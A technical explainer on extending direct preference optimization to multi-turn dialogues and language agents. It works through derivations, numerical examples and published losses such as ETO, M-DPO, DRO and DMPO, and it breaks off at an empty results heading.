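# Direct preference optimization for multi-turn dialogues and agents

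## How direct preference optimization works for one reply, and what more turns add

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between replies. Each training example has a prompt and two replies, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented direct preference optimization (DPO) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind most chat assistants of the time. RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score replies, then uses trial and error to train the language model to score higher. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that PPO, the usual algorithm for this second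 step, must keep four models in memory at once: the model in training, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward. DPO needs only the first two and no sampling during training.

The DPO paper came out in May 2023. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, it took until the autumn for people to find data and settings that worked, and open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made the method common. Work on longer interactions followed in 2024. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) applied the DPO loss to whole runs of agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment such as a simulated web shop. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) trained on preferences between complete conversations, but with its own reinforcement-learning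 algorithm rather than DPO. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) and *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) then derived versions of DPO for many turns.

### The loss for a single reply

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply y. Seen this way it is a policy, written π(y|x). Suppose that some reward r(x, y) measures how good each reply is. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty:

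average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The KL divergence is the average, over replies sampled from π, of the log-ratio log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the replies it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

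This problem has an exact solution. Written out, the policy should maximize the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns that into minimizing the average of

log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would be another KL divergence, which is smallest (zero) when the two distributions are identical. The denominator falls short only because its values do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum repairs that:

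Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x) is the partition function. It depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy but not on π, so it changes nothing about which policy is best. The best policy is therefore

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference policy and multiply up each reply according to its reward. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around and solved it for the reward:

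r(x, y) = β log[π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Suppose a prompt allows only two replies, with reference probabilities of 0.5 each, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1. The sum Z is 0.5e + 0.5 = 1.859, and the best policy gives the two replies probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Their log-ratios are 0.380 and −0.620. Adding log Z, which is 0.620, to each gives back the rewards 1 and 0. But the log-ratios differ by 1, just as the rewards do, so we can find the difference in rewards without knowing Z.

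Comparisons supply only differences. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, assumes that the chance of preferring one item to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 0.5. For a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l,

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Now put the formula for the reward into both places. Each reward brings along a term β log Z(x), and because both replies answer the same prompt, it is the same number twice. The subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute, and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm:

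loss = −log σ( β · [log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l] )

If the two replies answered different prompts, x and x′, the difference β log Z(x) − β log Z(x′) would remain in the formula, and there is no practical way to calculate it. Most of the problems with longer conversations come from this leftover term.

In an example with β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the preferred reply has a log-ratio of +2 partway through training, so the policy gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference policy does. The rejected reply has a log-ratio of −1, so the policy gives it about 37% of its probability under the reference policy. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The predicted chance that a judge picks the preferred reply is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. Before training, when the policy and reference were identical, the margin was 0, the predicted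 chance was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693.

The size of the next update depends on how wrong the prediction still is. Each pair's gradient has a weight of β · σ(−margin), here 0.1 × 0.426. A pair ranked in the wrong order, with a margin of −0.3, would have a weight of 0.1 × 0.574. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder objective without this weighting, which only raised the probability of the preferred reply and lowered that of the other, the model answered summarization prompts with one word repeated over and over.

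However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554, even though both replies have become less likely than they were at the start. Lambert warns of this and shows a training run of a small Olmo model in which the margin widens while the probability of the preferred replies can still drift down.

### A dialogue as a decision process

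In a short example dialogue, a user whose train was cancelled asks whether they are due a refund. The model asks whether they travelled on a later train that day, and the user replies that they stayed at home. The model then queries a database of the rail company's rules, which returns a passage granting a full refund to passengers who did not travel. The model tells the user to claim the full fare and explains how.

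The dialogue has three turns, each a complete reply or action by the trained model: the question y₁, the query y₂ and the final answer y₃, which ends the dialogue. The first two are each followed by an observation, which is text that the model does not write. Observation o₁ is the user's reply, and o₂ is the database passage. The state is everything in the conversation up to the model's next turn, so s₁ is the opening message, s₂ adds y₁ and o₁, and s₃ adds y₂ and o₂. A trajectory is the whole run, from the opening message to the final answer.

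A multi-turn dialogue can be modeled as a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action in a state, and the chance of each possible next state depends only on that state and action. Conversations meet this condition almost by construction, because the state contains everything said so far. Xiong and colleagues model mathematics with a code interpreter this way. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) does the same for chat, with a single reward at the end of the conversation.

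A single reply is already a long series of decisions, one for each token (a word fragment that the model produces), and Lang and colleagues note that their framework covers this case too. Within a single reply, each next state is the old text plus the chosen token. In the train dialogue, however, s₁ and y₁ do not determine s₂. The user could have answered that they took a later train, and the right answer might then have been different. Gao and colleagues stress this randomness as the contrast with ordinary single-turn training. A code interpreter adds little of it, since it normally returns the same output for the same code, but two people asked the same question can take a conversation in quite different directions.

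Judging a single turn also becomes harder. Lang and colleagues consider a chatbot that asks for details when it could have answered directly. People usually want a direct answer, but asking may be better if the chatbot lacks the information to answer well. A rater cannot tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next. Lang and colleagues therefore collect preferences only between finished conversations and call it naive to treat every turn as a separate single-turn problem. Their argument is persuasive for questions like the one about the later train, but weaker for a turn that is plainly wrong when the model writes it, such as a malformed database query.

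### Three simple ways to reuse the loss

The simplest approach is to train only the last reply, with s₃ as the prompt and two candidate versions of y₃ as the pair. DPO applies unchanged because both candidates follow the same state, so the partition function cancels as before. Rafailov and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which contains 170,000 dialogues that each end in a pair of replies. They evaluated the result only on test conversations with a single exchange, so their dialogue results don't show how well the approach works in longer conversations.

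Last-reply training is still common. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide for its fine-tuning service requires the preferred and non-preferred messages to be the last assistant message. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a fuller variant that uses APO, a relative of DPO. A conversation with n assistant messages yields n training examples, each with the full history up to that message, so the train dialogue would yield three. This trains the model on every turn, but each comparison still covers only one reply and not what follows from it.

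Preference data with longer histories does help. *Olmo 3* (2025) added synthetic multi-turn conversations to its preference data, and Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such data in *TurnWise*. They placed invented exchanges before existing prompts, kept the preference pair at the end, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with DPO. In their test, a judge model compares two answers from the trained model to the same request, one given late in a conversation and one given without the conversation. A win rate of 50% for the first means that the conversation did not make the answers worse. The win rate was 35.0% after training on single-turn pairs alone, 41.2% with 10,000 synthetic conversations added, and 44.2% with 20,000 conversations added, some of them from a model talking to itself. Each request in the test is self-contained and the earlier replies come from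 another model, so a better score shows that the model copes with a long history, but not whether it can steer a conversation.

The other two adaptations compare whole trajectories. Imagine a second run from the same opening message, in which the model wrongly assumes that the user travelled and the user has to correct it twice. A rater prefers the first run. Suppose that the log-ratios, partway through training, are these (the numbers are invented):

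| Text | Preferred run | Rejected run |
|---|---|---|
| The model's three turns | +0.6, +0.3, +1.1 | −0.2, −0.5, −0.3 |
| The two observations | +0.5, +1.5 | −0.4, −0.6 |

One option is to treat everything after the opening message as a single long reply. Xiong and colleagues note that earlier work on mathematical reasoning did this, and they object that it treats outside messages as if the model had written them. With the numbers above, the totals are +4 and −2, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.437. Half of that margin comes from the observations, because the policy has become better at predicting the database passage and worse at predicting the annoyed user's message. Training was not meant to produce either change, since the model doesn't write either text when it is used.

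The remaining option is masking, which means adding up the log-ratios of the model's own turns and leaving the observation tokens out of the loss. The totals are then +2 and −1, the margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554, the same as for the single pair earlier. Masked text stays in the context, so the probability of y₂ still depends on o₁, but the loss does not include the probability of o₁ itself. Song and colleagues implement this with an indicator that is 1 for tokens in the agent's actions and 0 for all others.

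Masking also follows from writing out the probability of a trajectory. That probability is a product of the policy's probabilities for its turns and the environment's probabilities for the observations. The user and the database behave according to the same rules whichever policy they face, so when Xiong and colleagues divide the trajectory's probability under π by its probability under π_ref, the environment's factors cancel. Only the turns remain:

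log-ratio of a trajectory = sum over its turns of log[π(yₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ)]

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn methods, describes extending the one-reply objective over a whole trajectory as the straightforward approach. The formula is simple, but after the first turn the two runs being compared pass through different states, each with its own partition function. Xiong and colleagues show that the summed loss does not always lead to the best policy.

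## When the DPO derivation holds over several turns

The partition functions of the later states mostly cancel when the two runs are compared, even though the runs share none of those states. They cancel because each one also appears in the value of the turn before it. What remains depends on how random the observations are.

### Working backwards from the last turn

Suppose a dialogue has H turns and earns a single reward u at the end. The policy should maximize the average of u minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, summed over all turns. Xiong and colleagues solve this problem backwards from the last turn.

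No turns follow the last one, so it is the single-reply problem with s_H as the prompt. The best policy's average reward from s_H, minus the penalty, is exactly β log Z(s_H). This is the soft value of the state, V(s_H). In the earlier example with two replies, the best policy had an average reward of 0.731 and a KL divergence of 0.111, and the difference, 0.620, equals log Z.

An earlier turn earns nothing by itself. Its worth, the soft Q-value, is the average soft value of the states it may lead to, taken over the observations that could follow. The Q-value then takes the place of the reward in the one-reply formula. The same step works for every turn back to the first:

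Q(s_H, y_H) = u

Q(sₜ, yₜ) = average over oₜ of V(sₜ₊₁), for t < H

V(sₜ) = β log Z(sₜ), with Z(sₜ) = sum over y of π_ref(y|sₜ) · exp(Q(sₜ, y)/β)

π_best(yₜ|sₜ) = π_ref(yₜ|sₜ) · exp(Q(sₜ, yₜ)/β) / Z(sₜ)

These are the soft Bellman equations. The value is "soft" because it is a smoothed maximum: for very small β it approaches the highest Q-value in the state, and for very large β the average Q-value under the reference policy. Taking logarithms in the last line gives

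β log[π_best(yₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ)] = Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ)

The right-hand side is the turn's advantage, which is the value of the turn minus the value of the state in which the model took it.

With two turns, the equation reads

β · log-ratio of y₁ = (average of V(s₂)) − V(s₁)

β · log-ratio of y₂ = u − V(s₂)

Adding the two lines nearly removes V(s₂). The first line contains its average over possible observations and the second its actual value, so only the difference between them stays. For any number of turns, Xiong and colleagues obtain

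u = β · (sum of the log-ratios) + V(s₁) + sum over t < H of [V(sₜ₊₁) − average over oₜ of V(sₜ₊₁)]

The value V(s₁) is the same for two trajectories with the same prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Each term in the final sum is a surprise, meaning the value of the state that the dialogue reached minus the value expected when the model chose its turn. For example, when the model asks the train passenger about a later train, "I stayed at home" might make a full refund easy to explain, while another answer might lead to a harder case.

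If the state and the turn fully determine the observation, every surprise is zero. The difference in rewards is then exactly β times the difference in summed log-ratios, and the masked trajectory-level loss follows from the Bradley–Terry model just as DPO does. Xiong and colleagues call this loss M-DPO and state that it is valid only for deterministic transitions. The formula printed in their paper has a sign error that swaps the preferred and rejected runs, so minimizing it as printed would train the model towards the rejected run.

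### An exact case with runs of different lengths

Suppose the rail assistant can answer at once, which earns a reward of 1, or first query the database. The query always returns the same passage. A good answer then earns 2, and a bad one earns 0. Let β = 1, and let the reference policy give both options equal probability at each decision.

After the query, the soft value is log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.434. At the start, the Q-values are 1.434 for the query and 1 for the immediate answer, so V(s₁) = 1.240. The best policy queries the database 61% of the time and, when it does, gives the good answer 88% of the time.

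| Run | Log-ratios of its turns | Their sum | Sum plus V(s₁) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, good answer | +0.194, +0.566 | +0.760 | 2 | 2 |
| Query, bad answer | +0.194, −1.434 | −1.240 | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate answer | −0.240 | −0.240 | 1 | 1 |

The differences between the sums equal the differences between the rewards, even though one run has one turn and the others have two. The query also keeps a positive log-ratio in the run with the bad answer. With enough comparisons, training on preferences between whole runs can therefore penalize the bad answer without penalizing the query.

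In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same result for the tokens of a single reply, where transitions are deterministic. The two replies can differ in length, but they start from the same prompt, so the prompt's value cancels and the ordinary DPO loss remains. They also proved that for any reward spread over the tokens, some set of log-ratios produces the same preferences and the same best policy, provided that both replies start in the same state and run to their end. A segment that stops before the end would leave the value of its last state in the formula.

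To test whether DPO assigns credit to individual tokens, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job and altered it to say $250,000 and "management position". The model's log-ratios changed mainly at the two errors. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples that the researchers call qualitative. They also suggest training conversational models and web agents this way. Their proof assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the model can never return to an earlier state. A growing conversation never returns to an earlier state, but a human user's replies generally make its transitions non-deterministic.

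### Why other papers say that the partition function cannot cancel

Shi and colleagues write that the dependence of Z on the current state "precludes its cancellation" in the multi-turn setting. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) repeat this in their paper on *SDPO*, a method for training social agents on segments of dialogue. The claim seems to contradict the table above, where the terms cancel.

The disagreement comes from what goes into the exponent. Shi and colleagues start from a formula where the best policy multiplies the reference policy by the exponential of the immediate reward. This is correct if the interaction ends after one turn, but over several turns it ignores later rewards. In the database example, the formula would have the assistant answer at once 73% of the time, because a query brings no immediate reward, whereas the best policy does so only 39% of the time. The formula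 also leaves a separate β log Z term for every state. With the Q-value in the exponent, each of these terms cancels with its counterpart from the previous turn.

The requirement that both runs have equal length comes from a different penalty. Shi and colleagues replace the penalty at each turn with one on the occupancy measure, the distribution of state and turn pairs that a policy visits. This leaves the same constant at every turn, and these constants cancel only if both runs have the same number of turns. Shi and colleagues divide by length to remove them, and Ma and colleagues select segments of equal length. With the usual penalty at each turn and deterministic observations, the partition function requires neither step, though equal segments may still be useful for other reasons. Ma and colleagues note that their loss is identical to the summed loss of Song and colleagues when the lengths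 match.

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cancels the partition functions within each state, because those along two replies differ and cannot cancel against each other as in DPO. A token's advantage is its Q-value minus the average Q-value in that state, and both contain the same β log Z. But the paper's Q-values assume that the reference policy writes the rest of the reply, whereas those above assume the best policy does. This choice adds a term to the loss, which sums the KL divergences between the reference and trained policies along each reply and takes the difference between the two sums.

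### When chance decides part of the outcome

For random observations, Xiong and colleagues bound the sum of surprises. With probability at least 0.9, its size is at most

4 · √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ²_H₋₁)

where σₜ² is the variance of the surprise after turn t. Nine equally noisy observations thus give a bound three times as large as one. Only variation in the value of the next state counts. Whether the passenger writes "at home" or "I didn't travel" makes no difference if both lead to the same answer.

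A small example shows the effect the noise can have. A dialogue has two possible openings, A and B, and the reference policy picks each half the time. Opening A leads to a reward of 5 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. Opening B always leads to a reward of 1. The policy has no choice in the second turn, so the log-ratio there is zero. As before, β = 1.

On average A earns 1.25 and B earns 1. These are their Q-values, and the best policy picks A with probability σ(1.25 − 1) = 0.56. Now suppose that raters compare one finished run of each kind and follow the Bradley–Terry model. If A got lucky, they prefer it with probability σ(5 − 1) = 0.982. If not, they prefer it with probability σ(0 − 1) = 0.269. Overall they prefer A in

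0.25 × 0.982 + 0.75 × 0.269 = 0.447

of the comparisons. The summed loss cannot tell lucky runs from unlucky ones, since the log-ratios are the same in both. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, its predicted chance that A wins is simply π(A), so training settles at π(A) = 0.447. The model now favours the opening that is worse on average, and more data of the same kind would only make it surer of 0.447.

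The error arises because the sigmoid flattens out. A reward of 5 is far better than 1, but a comparison it wins counts as only one win, whatever the margin. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the sigmoid would be almost straight over their range, and both the best policy and the learned one would pick A about 50.6% of the time. Noise is therefore most harmful when a single observation can determine whether the dialogue succeeds or fails.

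Two common choices make it worse. One is setting β to 0.1. With the original rewards, the best policy would then pick A 92% of the time, but the summed loss would train the model to pick it only 11% of the time. The other is always marking the run with the higher score as preferred, as many datasets do. Opening A would then win a quarter of its comparisons, and the model would learn to pick it 25% of the time, even at β = 1.

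Preferring B is a mistake if the aim is the highest average reward, as in the derivation. But a policy meant to win as many comparisons as possible should choose B, which wins 55% of them. Someone training a model on noisy conversations needs to decide which of these goals they want before choosing a loss.

The equal-length approach does not avoid the problem, since both runs in the example have two turns. Ma and colleagues describe the other speaker's replies as draws from an unknown distribution, so their setting has this noise too. The occupancy-measure formula has a related problem. In its ideal solution, the lucky outcome follows opening A 98% of the time, but no policy can change that outcome's 25% chance. Shi and colleagues concede that such constraints may make the optimum unreachable, and call their loss a good approximation.

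### Adding the missing value to the loss

The most direct fix is to estimate the surprises and include them in the loss. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network, a model that predicts the soft value of a state, and estimating the average over observations by sampling. The difference between the two runs' surprises then becomes a margin inside the sigmoid that varies from pair to pair.

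In the example, a lucky run of A has a surprise of 5 − 1.25 = 3.75, and an unlucky one has a surprise of −1.25. B has no surprise. At the best policy, the log-ratios of A and B differ by 0.25. Adding the margin gives 4 for the lucky run and −1 for the unlucky one, which are the reward differences that the raters saw. Training with the correct margin would therefore recover 0.56.

This method requires training another model, a value network, and needs data that show how else the user might have replied, whereas a log contains only one reply to each question. Xiong and colleagues remark that such a method would make direct preference learning harder to distinguish from ordinary reinforcement learning, and they leave it for future research. An inaccurate value network would also add its own error to every margin, so it is hard to say in advance how much of the benefit would remain.

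### Learning from scores instead of pairs

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, do without pairs. Their method, direct reward optimization (DRO), needs a prompt, one reply and a numerical score, such as 1 for a thumbs-up. With no second reply to subtract, the value of the prompt stays in the equation, and DRO learns it together with the policy by minimizing

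½ · average of ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] )²

The correct policy and value make this loss zero, and Richemond and colleagues prove that no other solution does, provided the data can contain every reply the reference policy can produce. In DRO, the replies come from an older or different policy, so dropping the value term would push the policy in the wrong direction. In many other reinforcement-learning algorithms, a similar term only reduces the variance of the updates and can be dropped without changing their average. Errors in DRO's value model also carry over to the policy, and the bound on their effect is inversely proportional to β.

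DRO would get the two openings right. It minimizes squared error, which fits average scores. These are 1.25 for A and 1 for B, so the fitted log-ratios differ by 0.25. A numerical score records how good a lucky run was, information that is mostly lost in a preference between two runs. But this example has only one real choice, and Richemond and colleagues derived DRO for a single prompt and reply. Their experiments also used the single-trajectory setting, where DRO beat the unpaired method KTO with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters.

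*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) extends the idea to many steps. Its method, OREO, trains a policy and a value model so that at each step

V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) = rₜ − β · log-ratio of yₜ

where rₜ is the reward for that step, usually zero before the end. This is the soft Bellman equation again, except that it contains the value of the one state that followed instead of an average over the states that might have. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) accordingly writes the next state in OREO as a fixed function of the current state and action. That suits written reasoning. For a human user, V(sₜ₊₁) would have to become an average, and the difficulty of estimating it from one recorded reply returns.

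### If raters judge decisions rather than outcomes

All of this assumes that raters compare rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that they prefer the run with less regret, meaning the run whose actions were closer in value to the best ones available. The regret of a turn is V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, yₜ), the negative of the advantage. The probability that a rater prefers one run to another is then the sigmoid of the first run's summed advantages minus the second's.

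Each advantage equals β times a log-ratio, so substituting the log-ratios gives the summed loss with no partition function, initial value or surprises left over. (Hejna and colleagues mainly use a version that rewards randomness in the policy, without a reference model, and say that it extends easily to the KL penalty.) The derivation covers any Markov decision process, including one with random transitions, and DPO is the special case of two one-step segments from the same state. Shi and colleagues object that the method compares only runs of equal length. Hejna and colleagues do define it that way, but the substitution works turn by turn and doesn't depend on length.

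In the example, a rater of this kind would compare the Q-values of 1.25 and 1, ignore how A happened to turn out, and choose A 56% of the time. Training with the same summed loss would then produce the right policy. So whether the loss is correct in a random environment depends on what the labels measure.

There is some evidence that people judge this way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) collected human preferences between short trajectories and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward. Hejna and colleagues give the example of two segments that both fail to reach a goal and so earn no reward. If one moves towards the goal and the other moves away from it, people would be unlikely to judge them equal.

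Their experiments mostly test the algorithm rather than this assumption. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, they computed the preference labels from the Q-function of an expert agent, so the labels followed the regret model by construction. The method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks when it had direct readings of the robot's state and one comparison for every two segments. When learning from images, it took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for a baseline that first learns a reward. Results with 100 or 500 real human preferences were mixed. The method scored 109.1 against the baseline's 88.6 on one walking-robot dataset and 48.3 against 71.6 on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single rater behind the second dataset followed fixed rules instead of judging regret. They named multi-turn dialogue as a promising use but knew of no suitable preference data.

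*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) further objects that two runs may end differently because different policies produced them, and that a model that treats both as the work of the best policy wrongly attributes the difference to chance. It proposes recording which policy produced each run and adding a KL term to account for it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the regret approach to the KL penalty used for language models and notes that uncertainty about transitions does not cause this mismatch in deterministic settings. The choice between reward and regret also matters less in those settings. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two models give identical preferences if transitions are deterministic and both runs start in the same state and finish in terminal states.

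For language models, I expect the reward assumption to fit most automatic labels, because a program that checks the final answer or the completed purchase evaluates only the outcome. A human who reads the whole transcript could judge the outcome alone or also the steps that led to it, depending on the instructions.

### A check before training

A simple test for the noise term is to stop a recorded run just after one of the model's turns and request the observation again, perhaps ten times. If the observation never changes, that turn probably adds no noise. If it does change, the next step is to continue the run several times from each version with the current model and compare the average final scores. These averages are a rough substitute for soft values, since they leave out the penalty. If the spread between them is small compared with the difference that a better or worse turn usually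 makes, the summed loss is a reasonable approximation. In the two-opening example, the averages after A are 5 and 0, while the openings differ by only 0.25, so the example would clearly fail the test.

A code interpreter usually has deterministic transitions. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes them for software engineering, which is reasonable if every run uses the same files and package versions. Unseeded random numbers, time limits, downloads and intermittently failing tests can all break the assumption, so it is worth fixing the seeds and removing unreliable tests before collecting pairs.

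On a live website, prices, stock and search results change between visits. Some changes are harmless, such as a different advertisement, but a sold-out product can determine whether the task succeeds. Using one frozen copy of the site for all the training data makes the observations repeatable, but the model may learn that copy's peculiarities. Giving each pair its own copy doesn't solve the problem, because the model cannot see which copy it has when it chooses a turn. Opening A would still succeed in a quarter of the copies and lose in the rest.

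Nobody can ask a human user the same question ten times and get ten independent first reactions. A simulated user can replace the human in the test, but it should sample its replies with realistic variety. With sampling switched off, its replies don't vary, so it will pass even if real people's replies would vary a lot. If the user only supplies a booking number, the spread will probably be small and the summed loss should be enough. In a negotiation, where one reply can settle the result, it is safer to collect numerical scores and train a value model, or to ask raters whether each turn was a good decision given what the model knew at the time.

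## Losses over whole trajectories: plain sums, discounts and length normalization

The simplest trajectory-level loss adds up the log-ratios of all the model's turns. Song and colleagues use it in ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimization), which trains agents on pairs of better and worse runs. Writing ℓₜ for the log-ratio of turn t, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β · [sum of ℓₜ over the preferred run − sum of ℓₜ over the rejected run] )

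Song and colleagues set β to 0.1 for web shopping and science experiments and to 0.5 for household tasks. They derive the loss by treating a whole run as a single reply to the task instruction, so there is only one partition function, and it cancels. This simplification causes no error when observations are deterministic, even if the runs differ in length.

Length can still distort the course of training. A failing agent often repeats an action until it reaches the step limit. Suppose the last 15 turns of a 20-turn rejected run repeat one useless action. If each of those turns reaches a log-ratio of −0.2, together they add 0.3 to the margin at β = 0.1. A pair's gradient shrinks as its margin grows, so the model can fit this comparison largely by unlearning the repetition, and it then learns less about the mistake that got it stuck.

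DMPO (direct multi-turn preference optimization), the method of Shi and colleagues, gives later turns less weight and divides by a measure of length.

### How DMPO arrives at its weights

Number the turns of a run from 0 to T−1, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. The occupancy measure d(s, y) counts a visit at turn t with weight γ^t. DMPO looks for the policy that maximizes

average of r(s, y) under d_π − β · KL(d_π ‖ d_ref)

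where d_π and d_ref are the occupancy measures of the trained and reference policies. The usual penalty compares how the two policies act in the states that the trained policy reaches. This one also compares which states they reach, and Shi and colleagues expect it to reduce the errors that build up when an agent strays from familiar situations.

The algebra is the same as for a single reply, with pairs of state and turn in place of replies:

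d_best(s, y) = d_ref(s, y) · exp(r(s, y)/β) / Z

r(s, y) = β log[d_best(s, y) / d_ref(s, y)] + β log Z

Here Z sums over every pair of state and turn, so the whole problem has a single Z instead of one for each state.

Shi and colleagues then apply the Bradley–Terry model to the discounted total reward of each run, in which the reward at turn t counts γ^t times. A run of T turns therefore brings along β log Z multiplied by

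1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

A run's discounted length is the sum of its turns' discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, with one term per turn. With γ = 0.9, it is 4.10 for five turns and 2.71 for three, so subtracting one such run's total from the other's leaves 1.39 · β log Z. DMPO divides each run's total by its discounted length. Each result then contains β log Z exactly once, so the term cancels in the subtraction.

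The last step replaces occupancy measures with probabilities that the models can compute. A state contains the whole conversation so far, so a run can reach it at only one turn and by only one route. Its occupancy is a product of the discount, the probabilities of the opening message and the observations, and the policy's probabilities for all turns up to t. Dividing by the same product for the reference policy cancels everything that the policy does not control:

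log[d_π(sₜ, yₜ) / d_ref(sₜ, yₜ)] = ℓ₀ + ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ

The first turn's log-ratio appears in all T of these sums, the last turn's in only one. Turn t collects γ^t + γ^(t+1) + … + γ^(T−1), and after division by the discounted length its weight is

φ(t, T) = γ^t · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

The DMPO loss is the ETO loss with each ℓₜ multiplied by φ(t, T), where T is the length of the run containing that turn. For T = 5 and γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16.

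The two runs of the train dialogue, with three turns each, had a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554 under the plain sum. The DMPO weights for three turns are 1, 0.63 and 0.30, which give a margin of 0.172 and a loss of 0.611. Most of the drop in the margin comes from the final answer, where the preferred run had improved the most.

No value of γ reduces DMPO to the plain sum. As γ approaches 0, only the first turn counts, and as it approaches 1, the weights of a five-turn run approach 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, because earlier turns still appear in more of the sums. Ma and colleagues print the weight without the leading γ^t that the derivation requires, so code that copies their formula will use the wrong weights. At γ = 0.9, the printed formula gives 1, 0.84, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.24 for the five turns.

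### Where the derivation breaks down

Shi and colleagues concede that the optimal occupancy measure may be unattainable. This can happen even without random observations. In the earlier database example, an immediate answer earns 1 and a good answer after a query earns 2. With β = 1 and no discount, the formula multiplies the occupancy of the good answer by e² but leaves that of the query unchanged, since querying earns nothing by itself. In the resulting "optimum", the assistant answers after a query 4.2 times as often as it makes one, which is impossible.

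Minimizing the loss always produces a possible policy, because the loss contains only the policy's own log-ratios. But fitting the preferences is no longer guaranteed to lead to the best policy. If comparisons in the database example follow the total rewards, DMPO with γ = 0.9 learns to query 66% of the time and then give the good answer 98.6% of the time. The best policy queries 61% of the time and then gives the good answer 88% of the time, and the plain sum recovers these figures exactly.

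This error is fairly mild, since the model still ranks the right options higher. Giving a turn weight φ has the same effect as changing its β to β · φ. Its updates are weaker at first, but the policy can drift further from the reference on that turn if training continues until the model fits the preferences.

The division by length is harder to defend, because it makes Z cancel by changing what the rater is assumed to compare, from total reward to a kind of discounted average. Suppose one shopping run earns a final reward of 0.6 after three turns and another earns 1 after five. With γ = 0.9, their normalized scores are 0.18 and 0.16, so the preference model ranks the worse purchase higher, even though the training labels, which come from the final rewards, rank it lower.

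Ma and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, correctly saying that DMPO normalizes length heuristically and without proof. They also argue that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and again in the total reward. This seems mistaken, because the γ^t inside d_π also appears in d_ref and cancels in their ratio, leaving only the discount in the total reward. One can still doubt that raters discount later rewards, but that is a separate objection.

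The correction by Ma and colleagues also has a gap. They remove the discount from the total, require segments of equal length and obtain a plain sum over turns. But the occupancy log-ratio at each turn still includes all the earlier turns, so substituting it properly would weight the turns of a five-turn segment 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The usual per-turn penalty, not occupancy measures, supports the plain sum.

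DMPO is therefore best seen as a weighting heuristic. It limits the influence of very long runs, since the weights in a run add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. It also concentrates training on early decisions, which makes sense when early mistakes spoil the rest of the run and the late turns of failed runs are mostly useless for training.

### Results in three simulated environments

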